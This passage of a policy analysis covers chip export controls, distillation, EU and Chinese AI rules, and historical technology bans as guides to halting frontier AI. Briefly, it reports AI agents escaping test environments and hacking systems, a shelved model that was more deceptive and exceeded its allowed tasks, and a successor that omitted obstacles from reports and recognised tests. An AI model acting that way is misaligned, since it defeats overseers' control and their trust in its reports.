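Trade statistics are a separate check. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over a quarter of the central estimate through Malaysia alone, so a total of several hundred thousand is believable. Some of the gap could have other causes, since customs agencies often disagree about where goods came from.

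American prosecutors can pursue people who divert the chips, but selling them inside China is legal there. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024, that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Nobody has proved that the missing processors went to China. Separately, universities on an American blacklist obtained the chips, according to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026).

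The smuggled share of China's computing power is close to the illegal share of India's cotton. But chips, unlike cotton seed, can't be used to grow more, so dealers must obtain every chip they sell. Breaking up a large smuggling ring can therefore reduce the flow of chips, and Epoch AI thinks recent prosecutions may have done so.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that this gave them more computing power than any other source.

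| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain, because cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. Most of the known capacity is in Southeast Asia, where Chinese firms dominate the rental market, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

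ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use these chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre. This objection seems weak, since the chips mostly exchange data with each other during training. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. If they are right, the rented chips matter a great deal for developing models.

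The rule of 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

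The rule counts computing power as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 and the limit is roughly 760 H100s. This is less than a tenth of the smaller number of chips Barnett gives for training a frontier model. Garcia Herrero says the limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Operators can't avoid it simply by dividing the work between sites, because the rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share their workload.

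The rule also requires licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Chinese companies had needed a licence to receive chips at their own foreign sites since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance confirming that this still applied, perhaps because some people had doubted it. The guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they already had but, as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, did not define "bona fide".

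It is too early to know whether companies will comply. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and the bureau is taking public comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so past compliance is also in dispute.

The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centre operators are already trying to find American customers for their capacity. If they succeed, some of the computing power that Chinese laboratories lose will go to their American competitors.

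Malaysia has more to lose than most countries because it attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that counted on Chinese demand are now at risk (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Even so, it has advised data centres not to serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). The rule could also become stricter, because American lawmakers want to add further controls to the annual defence bill (Wen, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026).

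### Whether the controls have held China back

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and their share had been falling. China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

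Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, adds that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described a shortage of computing power. Chinese companies have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, since it excuses delays, but they also have reason to play it down to reassure investors. US restrictions are not its only cause, because China discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington allowed them again.

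China therefore seems to have fewer chips than it would without the controls. The controls' effect on the quality of Chinese models is less clear, partly because laboratories found other ways to catch up.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need to see the stronger model's weights or repeat all the expensive work of building it. Companies commonly distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

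On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). Distillation isn't itself illegal, but the terms of service of two leading American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, restrict using their models to build competing ones. The restriction is therefore mostly a matter of private contract, like the Broad Institute's licence terms against editing embryos, and is hard to enforce in a Chinese court.

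Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's ability came from a competitor's model and how much from its developers' own work.

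American companies can limit distillation without winning a lawsuit, because every question passes through their systems and they can refuse to answer. Their safeguards seem to be having some effect. Z.AI, another Chinese laboratory, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but delayed it. A source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size and uses a new design. The company says this smaller model performs as well as much larger ones. If that is true, Z.AI has found at least a partial substitute for computing power.

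### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and most of the best such models are Chinese. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights on their own computers, so they can refuse a customer or change the safeguards. Nobody can do either for copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and says that a cluster of only a few chips can run a model that took thousands of chips to train.

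The gap therefore determines how long a restriction on closed models can keep an ability from people the developers would refuse. Estimates of the gap depend on what researchers measure.

- On a range of benchmarks, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026, and the best American open-weight model about six, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).
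- On cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

Both compare publicly available models. Laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the distance from the true frontier is greater.

The gap may grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributes the firms' difficulties to pressure from the American government and American competitors. But a rule that took effect in mid-November had little effect on the models available in early December. The first real evidence of its effect will come from the models that Chinese laboratories release, or fail to release, in 2027.

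### The European Union's new powers and postponed duties

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban training frontier models either. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in the EU, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

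The Commission has yet to test these powers fully. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model on sale but not against an accident during its development, and companies could use this gap in the law without moving abroad.

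The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because these duties don't apply yet, there is no record of compliance with them. The amendment also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, which began to apply on 2 December. The EU has delayed one part of the law while widening another, much as it narrowed its rules on gene-edited crops while keeping the older GM restrictions.

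### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for building models and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model on overseas computers, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

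The exemption covers what Chinese laboratories have already made public, which no government could retrieve. It also makes publishing a model easier than selling a private copy abroad, so the controls could encourage some companies to release weights. The strength of that incentive will depend on the simplified licence, which a new release might still need. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the government issues a final list. There is no public record yet of how many have done so.

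### Votes against data centres

American voters have restricted the data centres that AI depends on. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water and air pollution, so a developer who solved those problems might face less resistance.

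A local vote binds only the place that holds it, and a data centre can serve customers far away. Developers therefore have a reason to try the next county, as cloners and embryo-editing companies had to look abroad. No project is known to have moved because of the November votes, but a month is too short to tell. A developer that does move may also have other reasons, such as cheaper land or a faster grid connection.

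### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI has held back a model without any government requiring it to. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

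This restraint had a commercial cost, since customers could turn to competitors in the meantime. But it applied to only one release, and OpenAI kept developing models. The successor to that release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than OpenAI had planned for a new model.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the successor met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI says that the new model scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. That comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, according to the company's safety report,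 which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than at work, so a good score is less reassuring.

In mid-November OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess its work from inside the company. They may publish their findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). The groups could eventually provide independent evidence of whether OpenAI keeps to its own standards, though the company would still set those standards.

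## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

There is no ban on training frontier models, so people who argue about whether one would last have to reason from other technologies. Supporters and opponents both cite cloning, embryo research and GM crops but draw opposite conclusions.

### The case that people can refuse a valuable technology

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark runs, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Tegmark asked his interviewer to imagine how much money someone could make by producing a million clones of him with improved DNA. He said that scientists and the public had found the idea disgusting and that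 it was "eventually banned", and added, "We can do it again."

It isn't clear how anyone would have made money from human cloning, since a clone would take two decades to grow up and would then be free to work for someone else. Few people seem to have wanted a clone even where cloning was legal, so the case mostly shows that people can refuse something they don't much want.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists about ten technologies that people seem to have held back over safety or ethics despite their economic value, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, GM food and human cloning. She infers that economic forces are weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans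 a year.

Grace also argues that a ban can be worthwhile even if it can't last forever. By her standard, even Brazil's ban on GM soybeans achieved something, since most of its soybeans were still conventional in 2003, five years after the first court order. But GM food fits her list only in some countries, and farmers worldwide planted a record area of GM crops in 2025.

Confident predictions that nobody can stop a technology have been wrong before. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf cites the February 2001 cover of the magazine *WIRED*, which announced that someone would clone a human within 12 months. He thinks people call a technology inevitable to avoid showing that it is desirable, and he accuses AI executives of doing the same.

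Karpf's explanation for why cloning stalled doesn't transfer well to AI, though. He says scientists work in teams, answer to ethics boards and depend on public money, because private investors rarely pay for basic research. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, and building it advances careers rather than ending them. Karpf also says the arguments for cloning people were never particularly compelling, so cloning is a poor test of whether people can refuse a technology when the arguments for it are compelling.

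Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, uses the 14-day rule to make a more modest claim. "AI is too important just to be left to the AI community alone," she told TIME. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) finds the closest match for today's worries about AI in the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s. Britain banned research on embryos beyond 14 days but let earlier research and fertility treatment continue. In Harding's account, according to a Morning Star review, Mary Warnock won agreement for this during the culture wars of the 1980s.

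Harding therefore needs to show only that politicians can set a limit that most people accept, not that anyone gave up something valuable. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, replies that fertility treatment had an unusually clear purpose, which made its limits easier to debate and draw. AI companies sell the same model for thousands of purposes. The 14-day rule also hardly restricted scientists' work for its first 25 years, while a limit on frontier AI would cost companies money from the first day.

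### The case that AI is different

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that people can restrain a technology only when something else does the job about as well. People could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectricity, but several countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else compared with them. On this view, people can't restrain AI either, because it has no comparable substitute. The argument fits the record on GM crops and cloning, where people mostly obeyed the bans when they had a decent legal alternative.

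Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes Mechanize at length to rebut it. He objects that the company can explain away any technology people refused by deciding afterwards that it offered no decisive advantage. He also points out that governments can create substitutes, as they did by subsidising renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Drago hopes for something similar in AI, with tools that make workers more productive competing against systems that replace them. He adds that Mechanize is hiring, so it benefits if engineers believe the outcome is already fixed.

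The economic stakes might be larger than in any of the earlier cases. If AI took over nine-tenths of the tasks in an economy at almost no cost, and everyone moved to the remaining tenth, each of those tasks would have ten times as many workers. The economy could then produce ten times as much, even if every product still needed some human labour. This assumes unlimited cheap AI, workers who can retrain for anything and no shortage of land or energy, but even a tenth of the gain would nearly double output.

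No government has refused a technology on that scale. The nearest precedent is probably Britain's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. But Britain was trying to keep its industrial technology from rivals while using it at home, so the episode is a better guide to chip export controls than to a halt that applies to everyone.

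Other sceptics argue that restrictions on biotechnology did more harm than good. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, an essay subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", points out that GM crops, like AI, came from American public research and mainly American companies, and that most scientists thought them safe while some commentators warned of planet-wide catastrophe. The Genetic Literacy Project's opinion article *What regulatory and diplomatic steps are necessary to forge a transatlantic alliance* (2022) blames EU rules for driving academic laboratories out of the field and most of the industry to the Americas, while Europe kept importing huge quantities of GM commodities.

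The article is right that research left Europe, as BASF's move to North Carolina illustrates. But it counts only the losses, so it doesn't show that the restrictions cost more than they saved. European maize growers lost little, since most had no use for the one GM maize on offer.

In *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI* (The Hill, 2023), Christopher Caine and David Beier, a venture capitalist and former biotechnology executive, recall the alarm that followed Dolly and warn Congress against overregulating AI. But their examples include restrictions on laboratories in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and temporary pauses in some gene-editing research, and Massachusetts still became a centre of drug discovery. If anything, this suggests that an industry can flourish alongside a narrow ban.

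Tegmark debated Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI strategy, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. They mainly disagreed about whether anyone could write a narrow ban for AI. Ball said that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems that people want, such as one that solves the outstanding problems in mathematics and speeds up science without threatening anyone. He added that researchers can't learn whether such a system is safe without building large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt approved researchers, which would give them a dangerous monopoly.

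Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. AI companies would have to persuade independent experts that a powerful system met safety standards, as drug companies do before they can sell a medicine. That turns the ban into a licensing system. If no company could meet those standards, the result would resemble the EU's halt on approving GM crops.

### Gain, military value and copying

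Violations were more closely linked to private gain than to most other features of the cases, and in this respect frontier AI resembles GM soybeans in Brazil. A company that trains a better model than its competitors can sell it almost everywhere, and some companies use smuggled or rented chips to keep up. But Grace argues that a system likely to kill the people who build it is worth nothing to them, so developers would need little policing if they were sure of the danger.

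Developers seem less sure than that, and they also doubt that stopping would help. Tegmark told The World that company heads privately say superintelligence is more or less inevitable and so dangerous that only they can build it safely. A developer who believes this would give up the profit by stopping and would avoid hardly any of the danger as long as competitors continued. An embryologist who stopped at day 14 didn't face that problem, because another laboratory that grew embryos for longer didn't endanger anyone.

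None of the nine earlier restrictions covered anything of much military value, so they can't show whether a ban on a militarily valuable technology could last. Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison. The United States heavily classified its atomic research after the war, but the Soviet Union still built its own bombs within a few years, helped by wartime spies, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology. Most of the other states that considered nuclear weapons gave up on them. That offers little reassurance about AI, because the two leading powers went ahead, and a halt on frontier AI would depend on today's two leading powers.

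A trained model is even easier to copy than soybean seed, because a farmer has to wait a season for each new generation, while anyone with the weights can duplicate them in minutes and run them on a few chips. Training a new frontier model is more like cloning, since each attempt takes scarce equipment and skilled people. A government that acts before a model's release therefore only has to watch a few developers. If it acts afterwards, it has to try to control copies that have already spread, as Brazil did with GM soybeans in Rio Grande do Sul. Downloaded weights lose some of their commercial value as newer models overtake them, but any dangerous abilities they have remain just as dangerous.

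### Visibility, suppliers and substitutes

Large training runs are easier to detect than any violation in the earlier cases, because they use thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The research behind them is harder to detect, because an AI company can keep its methods secret and still earn money from the model, while academic biologists usually publish their work.

The concentration of chip suppliers is what would most help a ban on frontier AI hold. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, using memory and equipment from a handful of companies. Nothing in the GM crop, stem cell or cloning cases was as easy to monitor, except perhaps the soybean mills through which Monsanto collected its royalties. But the mills cooperated with Monsanto, while chip companies have a financial reason to resist a ban, since they profit by selling as many chips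 as they can.

Older models, and narrow ones built for a single job, could serve as legal substitutes. They would satisfy many customers, but a company trying to beat its competitors needs a better model than theirs. A shared limit is easier to obey than a unilateral one because no company falls behind if all of them have to stop at the same point.

### Moral agreement and moving abroad

People agree much less about frontier AI than about cloning babies. Tegmark said in his debate with Ball that 95% of Americans in a new poll did not want a race to superintelligence. That would be close to the level of agreement on cloning, but people can easily oppose something in a poll when nobody has yet offered it for sale. Similarly, many more Brazilians told pollsters they would avoid GM food than wanted its growers prosecuted.

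Work on frontier AI can also move abroad more easily than farming can. A company can rent chips in another country without relocating its staff, as Chinese companies have done in Southeast Asia. Even if no American company moved, competitors elsewhere would continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

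Matthijs Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog in 2022, also thought that the features he linked to unilateral restraint, such as a long development period without a product to sell, were absent or weaker for AI. AI companies have since brought many products to market. Maas still wanted governments to keep restraint available as a backup.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and his co-authors work at the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The draft sets two thresholds, measured in total arithmetic operations per training run.

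| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper threshold is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

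To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and require anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed on eight-bit arithmetic, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A single cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore break the prohibition, but only slowly.

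That protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need a ninth as many, and the same 16 chips could train it in under three months. The 14-day rule avoids this problem because an embryo reaches roughly the same stage on day 14 now as it did in 1990. Inspectors can count operations as well as days, but a fixed limit on operations allows more capable models every year.

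The draft would therefore also prohibit research that makes general-purpose models more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The proposal estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the prohibited research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions, and members could disrupt a project that continued anyway. The halt might last decades.

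The UN treaty on cloning is a discouraging precedent. Governments agreed in opposing cloned babies, but the treaty failed because they disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. Governments don't even agree that superintelligence should be stopped, and the draft AI agreement covers related research too. However, letting people keep using existing models might reduce opposition to the agreement, as the exemption for GM feed did in Europe.

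Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. They also concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and could give authoritarian governments new tools. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, as Ball does, has no reason to accept them.

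### How governments could lose the option

By the time governments want an agreement that is politically impossible today, it might no longer be technically feasible. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) describes the changes that could cause this and judges how easily governments could undo each one. Barnett co-wrote the draft agreement, so the paper extends the same group's argument and isn't an independent check on it.

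| Change | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Chips spread too widely to find | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to split a large training run across many small sites | With difficulty |
| Better methods let small clusters train dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
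| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| States refuse inspections | Yes |

Better methods could close the window fastest. Estimates of how quickly they reduce the computation needed range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the sixtyfold rate, a run that takes those 16 chips two years would take them 12 days a year later. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps home computers.

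Training a dangerous model would make restraint much harder, even if no one released it. Developers spread copies of a model across many chips during training and save many intermediate versions. A government that deleted all of them could not prove it to a rival. The government would also have to control the chips that could run the model, which are far more numerous than the clusters that could train it.

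Barnett's judgements about politics look optimistic. He treats company influence as reversible, but Brazil's government gave way once farmers had planted GM crops, and it never regained its earlier position. AI companies already have customers and investors who would suffer from a halt. He has a better precedent for inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

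Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should take cheap precautions now. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, limit the spread of chipmaking equipment, and make developers disclose what their models can do. The 14-day rule supports acting early, because Parliament passed it before anyone was running experiments it would have stopped. It is too late to do quite the same for AI, but nobody yet sells superintelligence, so a limit aimed only at much stronger systems would face fewer opponents than a limit on today's models.

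### Three restrictions worked through

We can't estimate the odds that a restriction on AI will last from the nine earlier cases, but they suggest how particular restrictions would erode. The three restrictions scored below are an agreement between the United States and China that sets a fixed cap on training compute but doesn't limit research; an American ban on releasing the weights of frontier models; and a refusal by the US government to fund frontier AI. The scores are judgements, as they were for the earlier cases.

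| | Cap on training compute | Ban on releasing weights | Refusal of public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private gain from violating | High | Medium | Low |
| Military value | High | Medium | High, so defence is probably exempt |
| Copying | Hard | Easy after one release | Not relevant |
| Visibility | High for large runs | High for a release, low for use | High |
| Helpers or suppliers | Many, easy to find | Few | Several |
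| Substitute | Partial, and improving | Good for most users | Good |
| Moral agreement | Low | Low | Low |
| Work moves abroad | Some | A lot | Little |
| Likely compliance | High | High among American companies | High |

Companies would probably obey a cap on training compute while it gradually lost most of its effect. They would have to hide thousands of chips to break it, but could legally improve their training methods or let a finished model work longer on each problem. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the cap was set. The two governments could lower the cap, but that would block training runs that companies had planned and paid for, so the governments would more likely leave it unchanged.

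This prediction would be wrong if, three years after the cap began, the best new models trained under it were hardly better than the best models of that size were at the start. It would also be wrong if inspectors kept finding secret training runs above the cap, because that would mean companies were breaking the rule, as soybean growers did, rather than working around it.

American companies would mostly comply with a ban on releasing model weights, because a release is public and they have a lot to lose. But the best open-weight models are already mostly Chinese, and they are only months behind the top closed ones. Americans who wanted a model they could modify would download a foreign one, and the government would be as reluctant to prosecute them as India is to prosecute farmers who grow illegal GM cotton. American developers would complain that the ban hurt only them. The most likely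 concession is an exemption for any model no more capable than those available from abroad, so the limit would rise whenever a foreign laboratory released a more capable model.

For this prediction to hold, a foreign developer would have to release weights with the abilities the ban was meant to withhold, probably within a year. The prediction fails if two years pass without such a release. That could happen if China restricted releases itself, since so few developers are near the frontier. A sharp fall in American use of foreign models would also count against the prediction, although download counts from public sites don't include copies shared privately.

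**Refusing public money** for frontier AI would resemble Bush's limit on stem cell funding, but AI companies depend far less on the government than stem cell scientists did. According to Chesterman, the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Companies produced all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022. Private spending has grown enormously since then.

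The refusal would therefore mostly hurt universities, including researchers who check companies' safety claims. More of these researchers would move to industry, which already hires about 70% of new American PhDs in AI. The refusal would be easy to enforce but would barely slow frontier AI development. If it rested on an executive order, a later president could end it in a day, and agencies could get around it even before then by classifying projects as defence.

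Researchers could test this by comparing American and foreign companies before and after the refusal, much as Furman and colleagues compared stem cell research with RNA interference. If the best American models fell well below their earlier trend, and nothing else had changed for American companies at the same time, public money mattered more to frontier AI than these figures suggest.
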